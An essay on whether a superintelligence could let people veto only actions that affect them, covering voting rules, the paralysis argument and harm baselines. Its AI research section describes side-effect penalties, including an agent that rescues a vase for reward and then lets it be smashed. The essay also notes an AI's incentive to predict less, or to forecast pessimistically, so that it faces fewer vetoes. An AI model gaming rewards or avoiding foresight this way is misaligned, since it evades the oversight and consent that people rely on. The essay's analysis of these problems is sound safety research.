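# Letting people veto only what affects them: can the rule work for a superintelligence whose actions affect everyone?

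## The rule and the question it raises

The self-regarding veto is a rule for a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Under the rule, each person can stop an action by refusing consent, whatever others want. The veto is "self-regarding" because people hold it only if, and because, the action affects them. The rule aims to protect individuals without letting any one person block everything the system does. Whether it can achieve this depends on what "affects" means.

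The usual setting is a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that pursues a goal on its own judgement without waiting for instructions on each task. (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Sovereign AI* cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the idea.) Suppose that its designers have succeeded in making it benevolent. A hostile AI is a different problem, because it could ignore a veto. Even a benevolent AI whose goal is long and healthy lives might operate on a man who has refused surgery, or move a village off a flood plain against the villagers' wishes, and it might be right about both the surgery and the floods.

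Economists have considered the same worry about human rulers. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) observed that if the common good were easy to determine and everyone pursued it, giving all decisions to one ruler who stayed benevolent might look perfectly rational. A dictator needs no time or effort to reach agreement. But people's interests differ, so anyone who thinks the ruler's decisions might harm them has a reason to want protection, even if it makes decisions more cumbersome. In November 2026, AI leaders publicly argued about a version of this question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives at other companies were opposing some Anthropic staff's view that people should hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns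 against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will.

### Majority, unanimity and the self-regarding veto

Under majority decision, the AI does what more than half of people want. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) illustrates how badly this can go with a thought experiment about an AI that obeys the Condorcet criterion, a principle from voting theory under which an option that beats every other option one-on-one must win. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option wins every pairwise vote, so the AI carries it out, even though the majority barely cares. Human majorities have reasons to hold back, since persecution can start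 a civil war and constitutions get in the way, but a superintelligence could persecute people without loss or risk. An AI could also weigh how strongly people want things, as in Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal that an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. But Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* raises the possibility that a selfish 90% would gain so much from dominating artificial people that even a strong minority objection would lose.

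The unanimity rule lets an action go ahead only if nobody objects. Its appeal is that it prevents uncompensated externalities, which are effects of an action on people who are not party to it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' laundry. Buchanan and Tullock's chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* points out that majority voting produces externalities too, because the outvoted must accept decisions that they can neither prevent nor claim compensation for. Only unanimity eliminates them. The drawback is that agreement takes time and effort, which rise steeply as the required number of people approaches the whole group, according to their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. When a decision needs only some of the group, the others can turn elsewhere if one person asks too much. When it needs everybody, each person can hold out for the whole gain, because nobody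 else can supply their consent. A superintelligence might make agreement much easier by bargaining with billions of people at once, but the losers would still have to be willing to accept compensation. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that they would, which seems fair for harms like dirty laundry. Cederborg argues that among billions of people any action, including inaction, makes things worse for someone, and he notes that some people want heretics to suffer for its own sake. If those people will accept no payment to give that up, and the heretics will accept none to endure it, nothing the AI could do would pass.

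The self-regarding veto is meant to keep the protection of unanimity without the paralysis. In another of Cederborg's examples, Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to go on being someone who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI could alter him with no side effects. An AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, but a self-regarding veto lets him refuse because the alteration is to him. Now suppose the AI offers Dave an ointment for his sore hands. A neighbour who disapproves of knuckle-cracking could block the ointment under unanimity, but not under the self-regarding veto. Zoning law does something similar on a small scale. Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where changing the permitted use of a plot may need near-consensus among the owners of nearby property, but not the agreement of owners across town. The ointment example assumes that the neighbour's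 disapproval, or irritation at the noise, does not count as an effect on the neighbour, and someone has to decide whether it does.

### An exact statement

Let i stand for a person and a for an action. To say what a does to i, one has to compare the outcome with some other situation, and that situation is the baseline. It might be the world as it is now, or the world as it would have become had the AI done nothing. Then:

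- E_i(a) is the set of effects that a has on i, relative to the baseline.
- D_i is i's protected domain, the set of effects on i that entitle i to a veto.
- Person i may veto a if and only if some effect in E_i(a) falls within D_i.

In symbols, person i has a veto over action a exactly when E_i(a) ∩ D_i is not empty. The action goes ahead unless someone with a veto over it uses that veto.

Suppose the AI plans a railway past Ana's house. Among other effects, she would get noise at night, a quicker journey to work and a worse view. If D_Ana includes loss of sleep but not loss of a view, the noise gives her a veto. Ben lives on another continent, and the only effect on him is that steel costs him a fraction of a cent more. If D_Ben leaves out price changes of that size, he has no veto, however much he dislikes railways.

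Under this definition, one protected effect is enough to give a person a veto, even over an action that leaves them far better off overall. Ana may block the railway even though the shorter journey is worth more to her than the lost sleep. Her motive doesn't matter either. Once the noise has given her a veto, she may use it because of the view, or in the hope that the AI will pay her to withdraw it.

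The self-regarding veto has two of its alternatives as extreme cases. If D_i contains every possible effect on i, and every action has at least some effect on everyone, then everyone can veto everything, which is the unanimity rule. If D_i is empty for everyone, nobody has a veto and the AI does what it judges best. Adding effects to D_i can give i a veto over more actions but never takes one away.

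### How quickly vetoes add up

Even if only a tiny share of people would veto an action, at least one person among billions probably will. Suppose that each of the world's 8 billion people independently has a probability r of having both the right and the will to object. The chance that nobody objects is then (1 − r) raised to the power of 8 billion, which for small r is approximately exp(−8 billion × r).

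| Share who can and would object (r) | Expected number of objectors | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | Effectively zero |
| One in 100 million | 80 | Effectively zero |
| One in a billion | 8 | 0.03% |
| One in 11.5 billion | 0.7 | 50% |
| One in 100 billion | 0.08 | 92% |

For a single action to have an even chance of avoiding a veto, objectors must be so rare that a population of 8 billion would contain fewer than one on average. An AI that needed ten approvals in a row, each with an even chance, would get all ten about once in a thousand tries.

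The formula assumes that people object independently, which may make a plan's chances look worse than they are. Real objections come in clusters, because people share religions, newspapers and neighbours. If all the potential objectors to a plan belong to one movement that either takes offence or doesn't, the plan is more likely to pass without objection than the formula predicts for the same r. But this seems unlikely to let any large plan through, because a single objector from outside the movement is enough to stop it, and it is hard to think of a public proposal that fewer than one person in a billion opposed.

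The share r depends on how many people have a veto and how likely each of them is to use it. A definition of "affects me" directly controls only the number of people. If n people have a veto and each would use it with probability q, the chance of approval is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance falls to even at about 69 people if q is 1%, and at about 693 if q is 0.1%. So when opposition is fairly mild, the rule can work for a street or a small village, but for a city it needs either a definition that excludes nearly everyone or a protected effect that hardly anyone objects to.

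### The dilemma of wide and narrow domains

A wide protected domain gives many people a veto over each action. As the table shows, the AI is then barred from doing almost anything, including things that nearly everyone badly wants, and the self-regarding veto in effect becomes the unanimity rule. A narrow domain avoids this, but it lets the AI impose every effect that the definition omits. If D_i covers only death, for instance, the AI may not kill Ana, but it may take her house, read her letters and sedate her for a year.

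A definition of "affects" that is neither too wide nor too narrow has to meet two demands. It must give a veto to everyone an action gravely affects, but to few enough people that useful actions can still go ahead. Several familiar ideas are attempts to find such a definition, among them John Stuart Mill's view that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, and Robert Nozick's picture of rights as boundaries that nobody may cross without consent. A careful definition could meet both demands for an action with trivial effects on billions and grave effects on a handful. But no definition can meet both for an action with grave effects on a hundred million people, because protecting all of them means giving out a hundred million vetoes.

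### Three test cases

The candidate definitions of "affects me" are easiest to compare on the same set of examples. In each one, the AI is competent and well-meaning, and it has truthfully told people what it expects to happen.

Suppose the AI has designed a medical treatment for one adult, who understands it and consents. The treatment still affects other people a little. Her brother thinks it is sinful and will lose sleep over it. Her employer gets her back sooner, her pension fund will pay out for longer, and somebody else waits an extra day for the hospital bed. Most people would say that only the patient should be able to refuse it. This is about as private as an action gets, so a definition of "affects" that gives the brother or the pension fund a veto here will probably give strangers a veto over nearly everything.

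A superintelligence might propose to cool the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Nobody could opt out, because everyone shares the same atmosphere. Many people would suffer less from heat, and most wouldn't notice the effect on any given day. But rainfall would probably shift as well, and some farmers could lose harvests. Those farmers seem to have as strong a claim to protection as anyone. But if everyone whose weather changes gets a veto, any one of about 8 billion people could block the plan, and leaving the planet to warm would also do harm.

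**The free factories.** The AI gives away automated factories that make ordinary goods at almost no cost. Nobody has to use them, but existing producers lose their customers and close. The AI has not touched these producers or their property. They lose only because other people choose to buy elsewhere, and in ordinary commerce a baker has no right to stop a better bakery from opening across the road. But losing a livelihood can hurt more than many physical injuries that a law would forbid, and if the factories make most goods, the losers could be a large part of the world's workforce. A veto would let one baker keep free bread from the whole town, but without it the AI could end her trade without asking her. People disagree about the right answer here, while they mostly agree about the treatment.

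## Affecting someone as making any difference to them

On the widest definition, an action affects a person if that person's life would have gone differently without it. Philosophers call this a counterfactual test because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, so it needs a baseline. In the notation above, D_i contains every difference the action makes to i, large or small, welcome or unwelcome.

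Under this definition, people only have to judge whether an action makes a difference to someone, not whether the difference matters. It also gives a veto to everyone whom an action gravely affects, including the farmers who lose their rain under the cooling plan and the baker whose trade the free factories end. But it fails on the medical treatment, where most people agree about the answer. The patient's brother could stop her treatment because he loses sleep, and a stranger could stop it because he waits an extra day for a hospital bed. People with no visible connection to her would have vetoes too.

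### How a car journey changes who is born

An identity-affecting action is one that changes which people will ever exist. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The paralysis argument*, hold that almost anything people do is likely to have this effect sooner or later. Their example is a drive to the supermarket to buy milk, and the mechanism works like this:

1. Each person comes from one particular egg and one particular sperm. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that if your parents had not conceived a child at around the time they did, you would never have existed.
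2. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of them fertilises the egg.
3. The drive to the supermarket slightly speeds up or slows down the journeys of many other people.
4. If enough people are on the road, one of them was going to conceive a child that day. The timing shifts, and a different child is born.
5. That child grows up, gets in other people's way and shifts the timing of further conceptions.

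MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has to disturb 700,000 people's days before step 4 becomes likely, assuming that a person produces one child per lifetime on average. This looks like a slip. They may have taken hours for days, since a life of 80 years lasts 29,200 days, or 700,800 hours. At one child per 700,000 days, people would have to live for about 1,900 years. In a 2020 interview, MacAskill put the number at 70,000 days, which implies a lifespan of about 190 years. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, introduced that interview with a third figure, 7,500 days, based on a life of 30,000 days and two children per person, but 30,000 divided by two is 15,000.

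If there is one conception for every 29,200 person-days, an action that disturbs k person-days changes k/29,200 conceptions on average. The chance that it changes at least one is about 1 − exp(−k/29,200).

| Person-days disturbed | Conceptions changed, on average | Chance of changing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.34 | 29% |
| 29,200 | 1 | 63% |
| 700,000 | 24 | Effectively certain |

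The correction helps MacAskill and Mogensen's argument, since an action needs to disturb far fewer days than they thought to change who is conceived. A railway that carries 100,000 commuters a day would change about 1,250 conceptions in its first year. Even the medical treatment disturbs enough days to change about one conception. A patient who recovers and returns to work slightly alters the days of the people around her, and twenty people's days over four years come to 29,200.

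The children born in place of others then change what happens to people who would have existed anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen cite estimates that an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that about three accidents in every 1,000 are fatal. Some of the new people will therefore cause fatal crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and some crashes that the people they replaced would have caused will never happen. The victims can include people who were already alive when the driver went out for milk. Wiblin and Harris estimate that after 100 or 200 years practically everyone alive would be a different person. So the patient's treatment eventually makes a difference to people on other continents who will never hear of her, and to nearly everybody born in the century after next.

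### The argument for doing as little as possible

MacAskill and Mogensen use these facts against non-consequentialism, the moral views on which the rightness of an act depends on more than its results. Their argument is about duties, not vetoes. It starts from the observation that every act affects almost everyone, and concludes that these views leave an agent permitted to do almost nothing. An AI could face the same restriction under a wide protected domain.

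The argument depends on four premises. One is the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing an equal harm. Most people think it is worse to push someone into a lake than to fail to pull them out.

The next is an asymmetry between harms and benefits. Philippa Foot imagines that you are driving to rescue five people from the tide, and the only quick route would mean running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must not take it. The doctrine of doing and allowing does not fully explain why, because by driving on you would also be actively saving five people. So non-consequentialists also need to claim that reasons against harming outweigh reasons for providing benefits of the same size.

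The third premise is that benefits, unlike harms, don't count for more when you bring them about than when you allow them. If you can use a vial of medicine to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five, you should hand it over. It would be odd to keep it on the grounds that saving a life yourself counts for more.

Finally, nobody has more reason to expect distant harms from going out than from staying at home, because the chains of cause and effect are too complicated for anyone to guess where they lead.

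Together, these points imply that you should stay at home. Let h be the weight of the reason against doing some distant harm, and let αh, with α less than 1, be the weight of the reason against merely allowing it. Suppose that each of N distant harms has the same probability p whether you go out or not, and that the milk is worth m. Distant benefits count equally on both sides and cancel. Going out is then better than staying in only if m is greater than N × p × (1 − α) × h. Since N grows with every generation, the right-hand side far exceeds m, and it would far exceed the value of most better errands too. The argument therefore implies that you should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen note that moving to a bomb shelter in Utah would not help, because you would disturb the traffic on the way there.

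They make the same point with an example called the Dice of Fortuna. You can earn a dollar by shaking a box of enchanted dice. If the roll is below average, somebody's life is saved. Otherwise, somebody is killed. They say a non-consequentialist should refuse the dollar, since the chance of saving a life does not make up for the chance of killing someone. But they think anyone who drives to the shops is taking the same kind of gamble with many more lives.

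They regard the conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the premises. The only escape they find promising is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected good outweighs all the incidental harm.

### Free choices and unforeseeable harms

Distant harms nearly always depend on other people's free choices. The driver who went out for milk did not crash the car that kills someone in 2090, so perhaps the death is not the driver's doing. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who sells weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them on civilians and would otherwise buy them elsewhere. The dictator's free choice doesn't excuse the trader. That seems right, but the trader knows how the weapons will be used, while the driver has no idea that anyone will die in 2090. The example shows only that someone else's choice doesn't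 always excuse us, not that it never does.

The counterfactual definition also gives an odd result in the case of the arms trader. The victims would have been shot anyway, with a competitor's guns, so under this definition, if the sale affects them at all, it is because the guns arrive on a different day, not because the guns kill them.

Another reply, from the philosopher James Lenman, is that people should normally disregard consequences that even a conscientious person could not foresee. But unlikely harms can still matter. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a button whose chance of killing one person is just small enough to ignore. If you learn that it would instead kill a million people with the same probability, you have to reconsider whether you can ignore the risk.

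In her doctoral thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, which defends the doctrine of doing and allowing, Unruh (2020) also rejects the defence that we don't know who our victims will be. Nobody can foresee who will die because of a trip to the shops, or when, but anyone who has followed the argument can foresee that some people will. She compares this to tipping a chemical into a well, knowing only that it will turn poisonous one day.

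### People who would not otherwise exist

The non-identity problem is Parfit's puzzle about acts that determine who is born. If harming people means making them worse off than they would have been, an act cannot easily harm someone who would not have existed without it. This seems to limit the paralysis argument, because after enough generations there will eventually be nobody left who would have existed whether or not the act was done.

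MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many non-consequentialists reject this account of harm. They also expect that, for hundreds or thousands of years, some people will be born who would have existed either way. That is hard to reconcile with MacAskill's suggestion in the interview that after perhaps a century, basically everybody would be a different person from those who would otherwise have existed. If the change is that fast, the objection is stronger than their paper allows, but a century of altered car crashes is still a great deal of harm compared with the benefit of buying a pint of milk.

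A veto raises a more practical problem, because people who do not exist yet cannot refuse anything. Someone could be appointed to refuse for them, but it is unclear what such a trustee should say. If the railway goes ahead, the people born because of it will mostly be glad to be alive, so they probably would not have wanted to block it, while the people who would have been born instead will never exist to object. A trustee for all possible people would have to choose between the two groups, and knowing that the railway makes a difference to both would not help the trustee decide.

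### Risks that nobody would mind

MacAskill thinks the most promising reply for a non-consequentialist who wants to lead a normal life is that nobody would object to the drive if asked beforehand. The drive is as likely to postpone any given person's death as to hasten it, so strangers are indifferent, and the driver benefits by getting milk. Economists call this an *ex ante* Pareto improvement, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses, judged by what people can expect in advance.

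This principle permits too much. MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this saves a greater number of patients on board. The ambulance would raise every resident's chance of survival, but buying it still seems wrong, for the same reason that it seems wrong to drive over one person to reach and save five. In the interview, MacAskill added the example of a lottery that picks people at random to be killed for their organs, which would also raise everyone's life expectancy.

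Unruh accepts the appeal to prior risk but narrows it. She asks whether an action raises anyone's risk of suffering a particular harm, not whether it leaves them better off on balance. A product that increases the risk of one cancer still exposes people to that cancer, even if it reduces the risk of another. The ambulance fails this test because it makes residents more likely to be run over, although it also makes them more likely to survive other emergencies. The drive to the supermarket passes, and Unruh likens it to replacing one loose rock on a motorway bridge with another that is equally likely to fall. The swap may change which driver gets hit, but each driver faces the same danger as before.

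Her later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), turns this into a general view. When behaviour does not increase anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In the inequality above, α becomes 1 for these effects, the right-hand side falls to zero, and you may buy the milk. This seems the best of the replies, because it explains why the well and ambulance cases differ from ordinary life while still counting distant deaths. It works only if the effects are unpredictable, so that nobody's prior risk goes up.

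The philosopher Richard Chappell discussed a different solution in a blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), crediting the idea to David O'Brien. The doctrine of double effect puts special restrictions on harms that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers do neither, so those restrictions don't stop them from shopping. Chappell doubts that this is enough for most non-consequentialists, who also want to condemn running over one person on the way to saving five, even though the death is only a side effect. A veto built on the same doctrine would have a similar gap. The farmers under the cooling plan could not object to losing their harvests, because the AI never meant to shift the rain.

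Chappell suspects that our intuitions mostly follow how vivid the victim is. We react more strongly to a person we can see or touch than to an unknown person who dies in the next century. If so, the intuition that the drive is harmless may rest only on our inability to picture who dies.

### From a duty to a veto

A duty not to harm people binds an agent whatever those people think, whereas a veto stops an action only if somebody uses it. MacAskill remarked in the interview that consent can make harms permissible. The self-regarding veto requires less than active consent, since an action goes ahead unless someone refuses. So an AI might affect everyone on Earth and still be free to act if nobody vetoes the action. In the earlier calculation, the counterfactual definition sets n, the number of people with a veto, at about 8 billion, but it doesn't determine q, the chance that each of them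 would use it.

Among people who care only about how their own lives will go, q should be close to zero for distant and unpredictable effects. A cautious person might turn down a fair bet but would have no selfish reason to block the trip to the supermarket, because a stranger's risk of a car crash would be about the same without it. The Dice of Fortuna also looks less sinister if people can answer for themselves. If nobody knows who the dice might save and who they might kill, everyone's risk of death is roughly the same whether or not the dice roll, so nobody has a selfish reason to refuse. But if one of the two is dying in hospital and the other is healthy, the healthy one will refuse.

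But people care about more than how their own lives will go, and the rule as stated lets anyone affected object for any reason. Under the counterfactual definition, the brother who thinks the treatment sinful has a veto. So does every stranger who agrees with him, because the patient's recovery will alter their lives too. Dave's neighbour can again block the ointment, because Dave's trip to the chemist will hold up the queue. With 8 billion people entitled to object, even a rate of one objector per billion would almost certainly block an action, so in practice the counterfactual definition brings back the unanimity rule.

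MacAskill and Mogensen suggest that a person under a duty might justify some harm by doing an enormous amount of good for the long-term future. An AI facing a veto can't use this justification either, because one refusal stops the action no matter how much everyone else would gain.

One could repair the definition by giving a veto only to people who can expect to lose. Unruh's test suggests one version, in which a person may object if the action raises their risk of some particular harm. Most strangers would then have no say in the medical treatment, while the farmers would keep their veto over the cooling plan. This is an improvement, but someone now has to decide what counts as a harm, including whether the brother's lost sleep is one. The counterfactual definition was attractive because it required no such decision.

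### When the AI can see further than people can

The argument that nobody would mind relies on ignorance, and a superintelligence might know more. Unruh describes an officer running an emergency vaccination campaign who can use vials from either of two storerooms. Some vials in each are contaminated and will cause the disease, and there is no time to test them. The officer uses the second storeroom because it means less paperwork. This changes who falls ill but raises no one's risk, and it seems permissible. A superintelligence that could work out which vials were contaminated and who would receive them would throw those vials away, so here its foresight would protect people and give them less to object to.

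People can't always remove the source of a harm themselves. Suppose the AI predicts that Dave will die in a crash in thirty years' time if it builds the railway, and that Ines will if it doesn't. Both are indifferent to the railway until the AI tells them this, after which Dave will veto it and Ines will plead for it. Telling them doesn't change how many people the railway affects, but it gives Dave an excellent reason to object. In a population of billions, a great many people would be in Dave's position.

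Even a superintelligence probably couldn't make predictions like this. To name the victim of a crash decades away, it would have to track differences of milliseconds through millions of conceptions, and everything the resulting people did. A more realistic AI could predict effects only up to a point. It might tell Dave that the railway raises his lifetime risk of dying in a crash from 1.3% to 1.31%. That gives him a slight reason to object, but how large a risk should entitle him to a veto is a separate question. Still, as prediction improved, some people who had been indifferent would have something to lose. An AI may foresee an effect that a human planner could call unforeseeable, and go ahead anyway. If Chappell is right about vividness, distant deaths would also be much harder to dismiss once an AI could name the victims.

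If people may object only to the effects the AI can predict for them, it has an incentive to predict less, because it would then face fewer vetoes. It could be truthful about everything it knows and still avoid finding out how its actions would affect Dave. Any rule that relies on foresight would therefore need to specify how much effort the AI must put into predicting its effects on people.

It would also need to say when people may object. Contractualists, who judge principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them, similarly disagree about whether objections should rest on people's prospects beforehand or on how things turn out. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* finds problems with both answers. Judging by prospects gives too much importance to whether anyone happens to know who the victims are, as with Dave and Ines, while judging by outcomes has counterintuitive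 results for activities that impose small risks across society. Barbara Fried's *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012) warns that these are two perspectives on the same conduct, and that people who think "harm to others" can separate good risks from bad ones have confused the two perspectives.

The ambulance is a good test of when people should be able to use their veto. If every resident agreed to buy it, knowing how it worked, much of the unease goes away, because they have accepted the risk. But the pedestrian who sees it coming towards her will want her veto back. If she can have it, every approval is provisional, and any project that would eventually hurt someone can be halted once the victim is known. If she can't, she is bound by a choice she made before she knew she would be the one in the road.

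## Affected compared with what: baselines, omissions and the effects of a veto

Whether an action affects Ana depends on the baseline we compare it with. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives the example of a patient whose treatment slows his decline without stopping it. He is worse off than he was before the treatment, but better off than he would have been without it. Someone who compares only his condition before and after the treatment will wrongly attribute the decline to the doctor.

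Some philosophers deny that harm is comparative and hold that being badly off is a harm in itself, a view that Unruh (2022) discusses in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*. But a veto is a power over actions, so Ana would still need a comparison to show that the AI's action put her in a bad state she wasn't already in. By contrast, according to Eggleston in *Some Acts Really Harm*, Alastair Norcross thinks we can say only that an act leaves someone worse off than one alternative and better off than another, never that it simply harms them. Eggleston disagrees. The designers of a veto could apply one baseline to everyone without settling this dispute, but they would have to choose which one, and different baselines give the veto to different people.

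### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is Ana's situation on some earlier date. People can observe the past, and Unruh defends a before-and-after comparison of this kind. But it works poorly for the declining patient, and it doesn't cover people who have no past. In *Harm and Criminalization*, Petersen (2020) mentions the objection that a child born blind was never better off, even if the parents deliberately caused the blindness during the pregnancy.

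The do-nothing baseline is what would happen if the AI did nothing now, which can differ from what would happen if it did what it otherwise would have done. Immerman discusses Norcross's example of a coach who chokes a philosopher but, without his anger management classes, would have dismembered him. The choking is a benefit compared with dismemberment, but a harm compared with leaving the philosopher alone, and it seems right to call it a harm. Similarly, Ana should be able to veto an AI's taking half of her garden even if it had been planning to take all of it.

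The no-AI baseline is what would have happened if the AI had never existed. A comparison with it counts the effects of everything the AI has done so far, not only its latest action.

Finally, the entitlement baseline is whatever Ana is due. Joseph Raz, whom Tahzib quotes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, argued that you can harm people by denying them what is due to them, even if this leaves them no worse off than before. But people can be obliged to do harm. Immerman imagines a parent who can stop a dog from attacking a toddler only by hitting it with a rock. If the baseline is a world in which the parent does what duty requires, hitting the dog doesn't count as harming it, though it obviously does harm it. Similarly, if the AI is right to move a village off a flood plain, the villagers might not count as affected, and they would then lose their veto whenever the AI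 had a good enough reason to override them.

Petersen makes a related objection to principles that allow the state to punish only harmful conduct. If you need a moral theory to decide which harms count, you can use that theory to decide what to punish, without the harm principle. Similarly, anyone who could list what every person is due would already have decided most of what the AI may do.

### The cooling plan under each baseline

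In *Geoengineering Harms and Compensation*, Bunzl (2011) imagines Canadian farmers whose harvests have grown as the planet warmed and Ugandan farmers whose harvests have shrunk. Both groups lose the same amount when the planet is cooled. The Canadians lose what they gained from the warming, while the Ugandans get less rain and so add to the losses they had already suffered from it. In *Ethical and Technical Challenges in Compensating for Harm Due to Solar Radiation*, Svoboda and Irvine describe a poor country where cooling would cause a drought, but the rising sea would do more damage without cooling.

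The table compares a farmer from each place with a farmer in Punjab whose fields the AI irrigated ten years ago. The harvests, in tonnes per hectare, are invented. The example assumes that everyone is entitled to seven tonnes, and that farmers may veto the plan only if it leaves their harvest below the baseline.

| Farmer | With cooling | Past (before the warming) | AI does nothing now | AI never existed | Entitlement |
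|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Uganda | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Low-lying coast | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Punjab | 7 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| **Who has a veto** | | Uganda, coast | Canada, Uganda, Punjab | Canada, Uganda | Uganda |

Only the Ugandan has a veto in every column. The farmer on the coast can block the plan under the past baseline, even though the plan more than doubles the harvest he would otherwise get. Who has a veto within a column also depends on how its baseline is defined. If the past means last year rather than the time before the warming, the Canadian has a veto too. If people are entitled to the harvests they would have had in an unwarmed world, the farmer on the coast has a veto along with the Ugandan.

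Harding, Vecchi and colleagues estimate that 1 °C of cooling in 2080, in a world 2.5 °C warmer than pre-industrial levels, would prevent more than 400,000 deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.2 million more deaths to 2.7 million fewer. Deaths would fall in hotter, poorer regions and rise in cooler, richer ones, so many people in rich countries would have a veto if the baseline is doing nothing. But compared with the pre-industrial climate, the same people would probably face less danger from cold, because the cooled world would still be 1.5 °C warmer.

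Cooling the planet could not bring back the old climate. Harvard's Salata Institute (2024) notes that a cooled planet would have new regional rainfall patterns, though it may well be safer than a warmer planet without cooling. So if any change from past weather counts as an effect under the past baseline, nearly everyone on Earth is affected.

The do-nothing baseline is hard to apply because nobody can observe a world in which the AI did nothing. Svoboda and Irvine point out that the baseline depends on how much people would have emitted. If they would have burned much more coal, cooling saves almost everyone from something worse, and few people have a veto. If they would have cut emissions quickly, the plan leaves more people worse off, and more of them have a veto. An AI that made these forecasts itself could reduce the number of vetoes by being pessimistic about what people would have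 done.

### The same choice in AI research

AI researchers had to choose a baseline when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects. A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. One method gives the agent a reward of r − β × d at each step, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty.

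Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated worlds. The first was the starting state, which corresponds to the past. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With two of the three measures of d, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the world as it was, because a dish can't be restored once it has been eaten. A superintelligence with this baseline might try to stop people from making any irreversible change.

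They then compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted, which is close to the no-AI baseline. The agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it off the end. With several versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, under the no-AI baseline, the AI could take away most of the irrigation it gave the farmer in Punjab, and he would have no grounds to object.

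The best results came from comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, as in the do-nothing baseline. This removed both problems, as long as the agent also simulated the future to catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt. Turner and colleagues (2020) used the same baseline in attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues note that an early version checked the future at only one point and so missed anything that happened later. It also penalised both increases and decreases in that ability, which can discourage useful changes.

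But doing nothing is not always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside, so an AI judged against doing nothing is not penalized for spilling the coffee itself. A superintelligence that ran the power grid would be in a similar position. If it did nothing, a blackout would spoil everything in Ana's freezer, so taking her food would leave her no worse off by comparison.

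Later work has mostly changed other parts of the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the strength of the penalty as the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often the agent breaks its limits. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in testing rather than in training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that do one another favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm in these risky cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

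According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Kosoy proposed in 2021 to measure an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. If a veto used this baseline, Ana would compare the AI's management of the grid with management by human engineers, which makes more sense than comparing it with a blackout. The baseline is less helpful for things that only a superintelligence could do.

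### Withholding a cure

Suppose the AI could supply a cure for Ines's illness and doesn't. Under the do-nothing baseline, it has not affected her, because she is as ill as she would be if the AI did nothing. Under the past baseline, it has affected her, because she was healthier last year. Under the entitlement baseline, the answer depends on whether she is entitled to the cure.

The no-AI baseline seems to imply that the AI has not affected Ines, because without the AI there would be no cure to withhold. But if researchers stopped looking for a cure because they expected the AI to find one, she may be worse off than if the AI had never existed. This kind of harm could be common in a world that relies on a superintelligence, and the do-nothing baseline does not count it.

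There are reasons not to count every failure to help as an effect. Klocksiem (2022) discusses a case in which Robin would be better off if Batman gave him a new set of golf clubs, but Batman doesn't harm Robin by not giving them to him. Immerman adds that a failure to help, such as letting your niece drown when you are supposed to be watching her, can be very wrong without being a harm.

If Ines could veto the AI's decision to withhold the cure, the AI would have to supply it, so her veto would be a power to give orders. Such orders can conflict. If two patients need the only dose, each can forbid the AI to withhold it from them, and the AI can't obey both.

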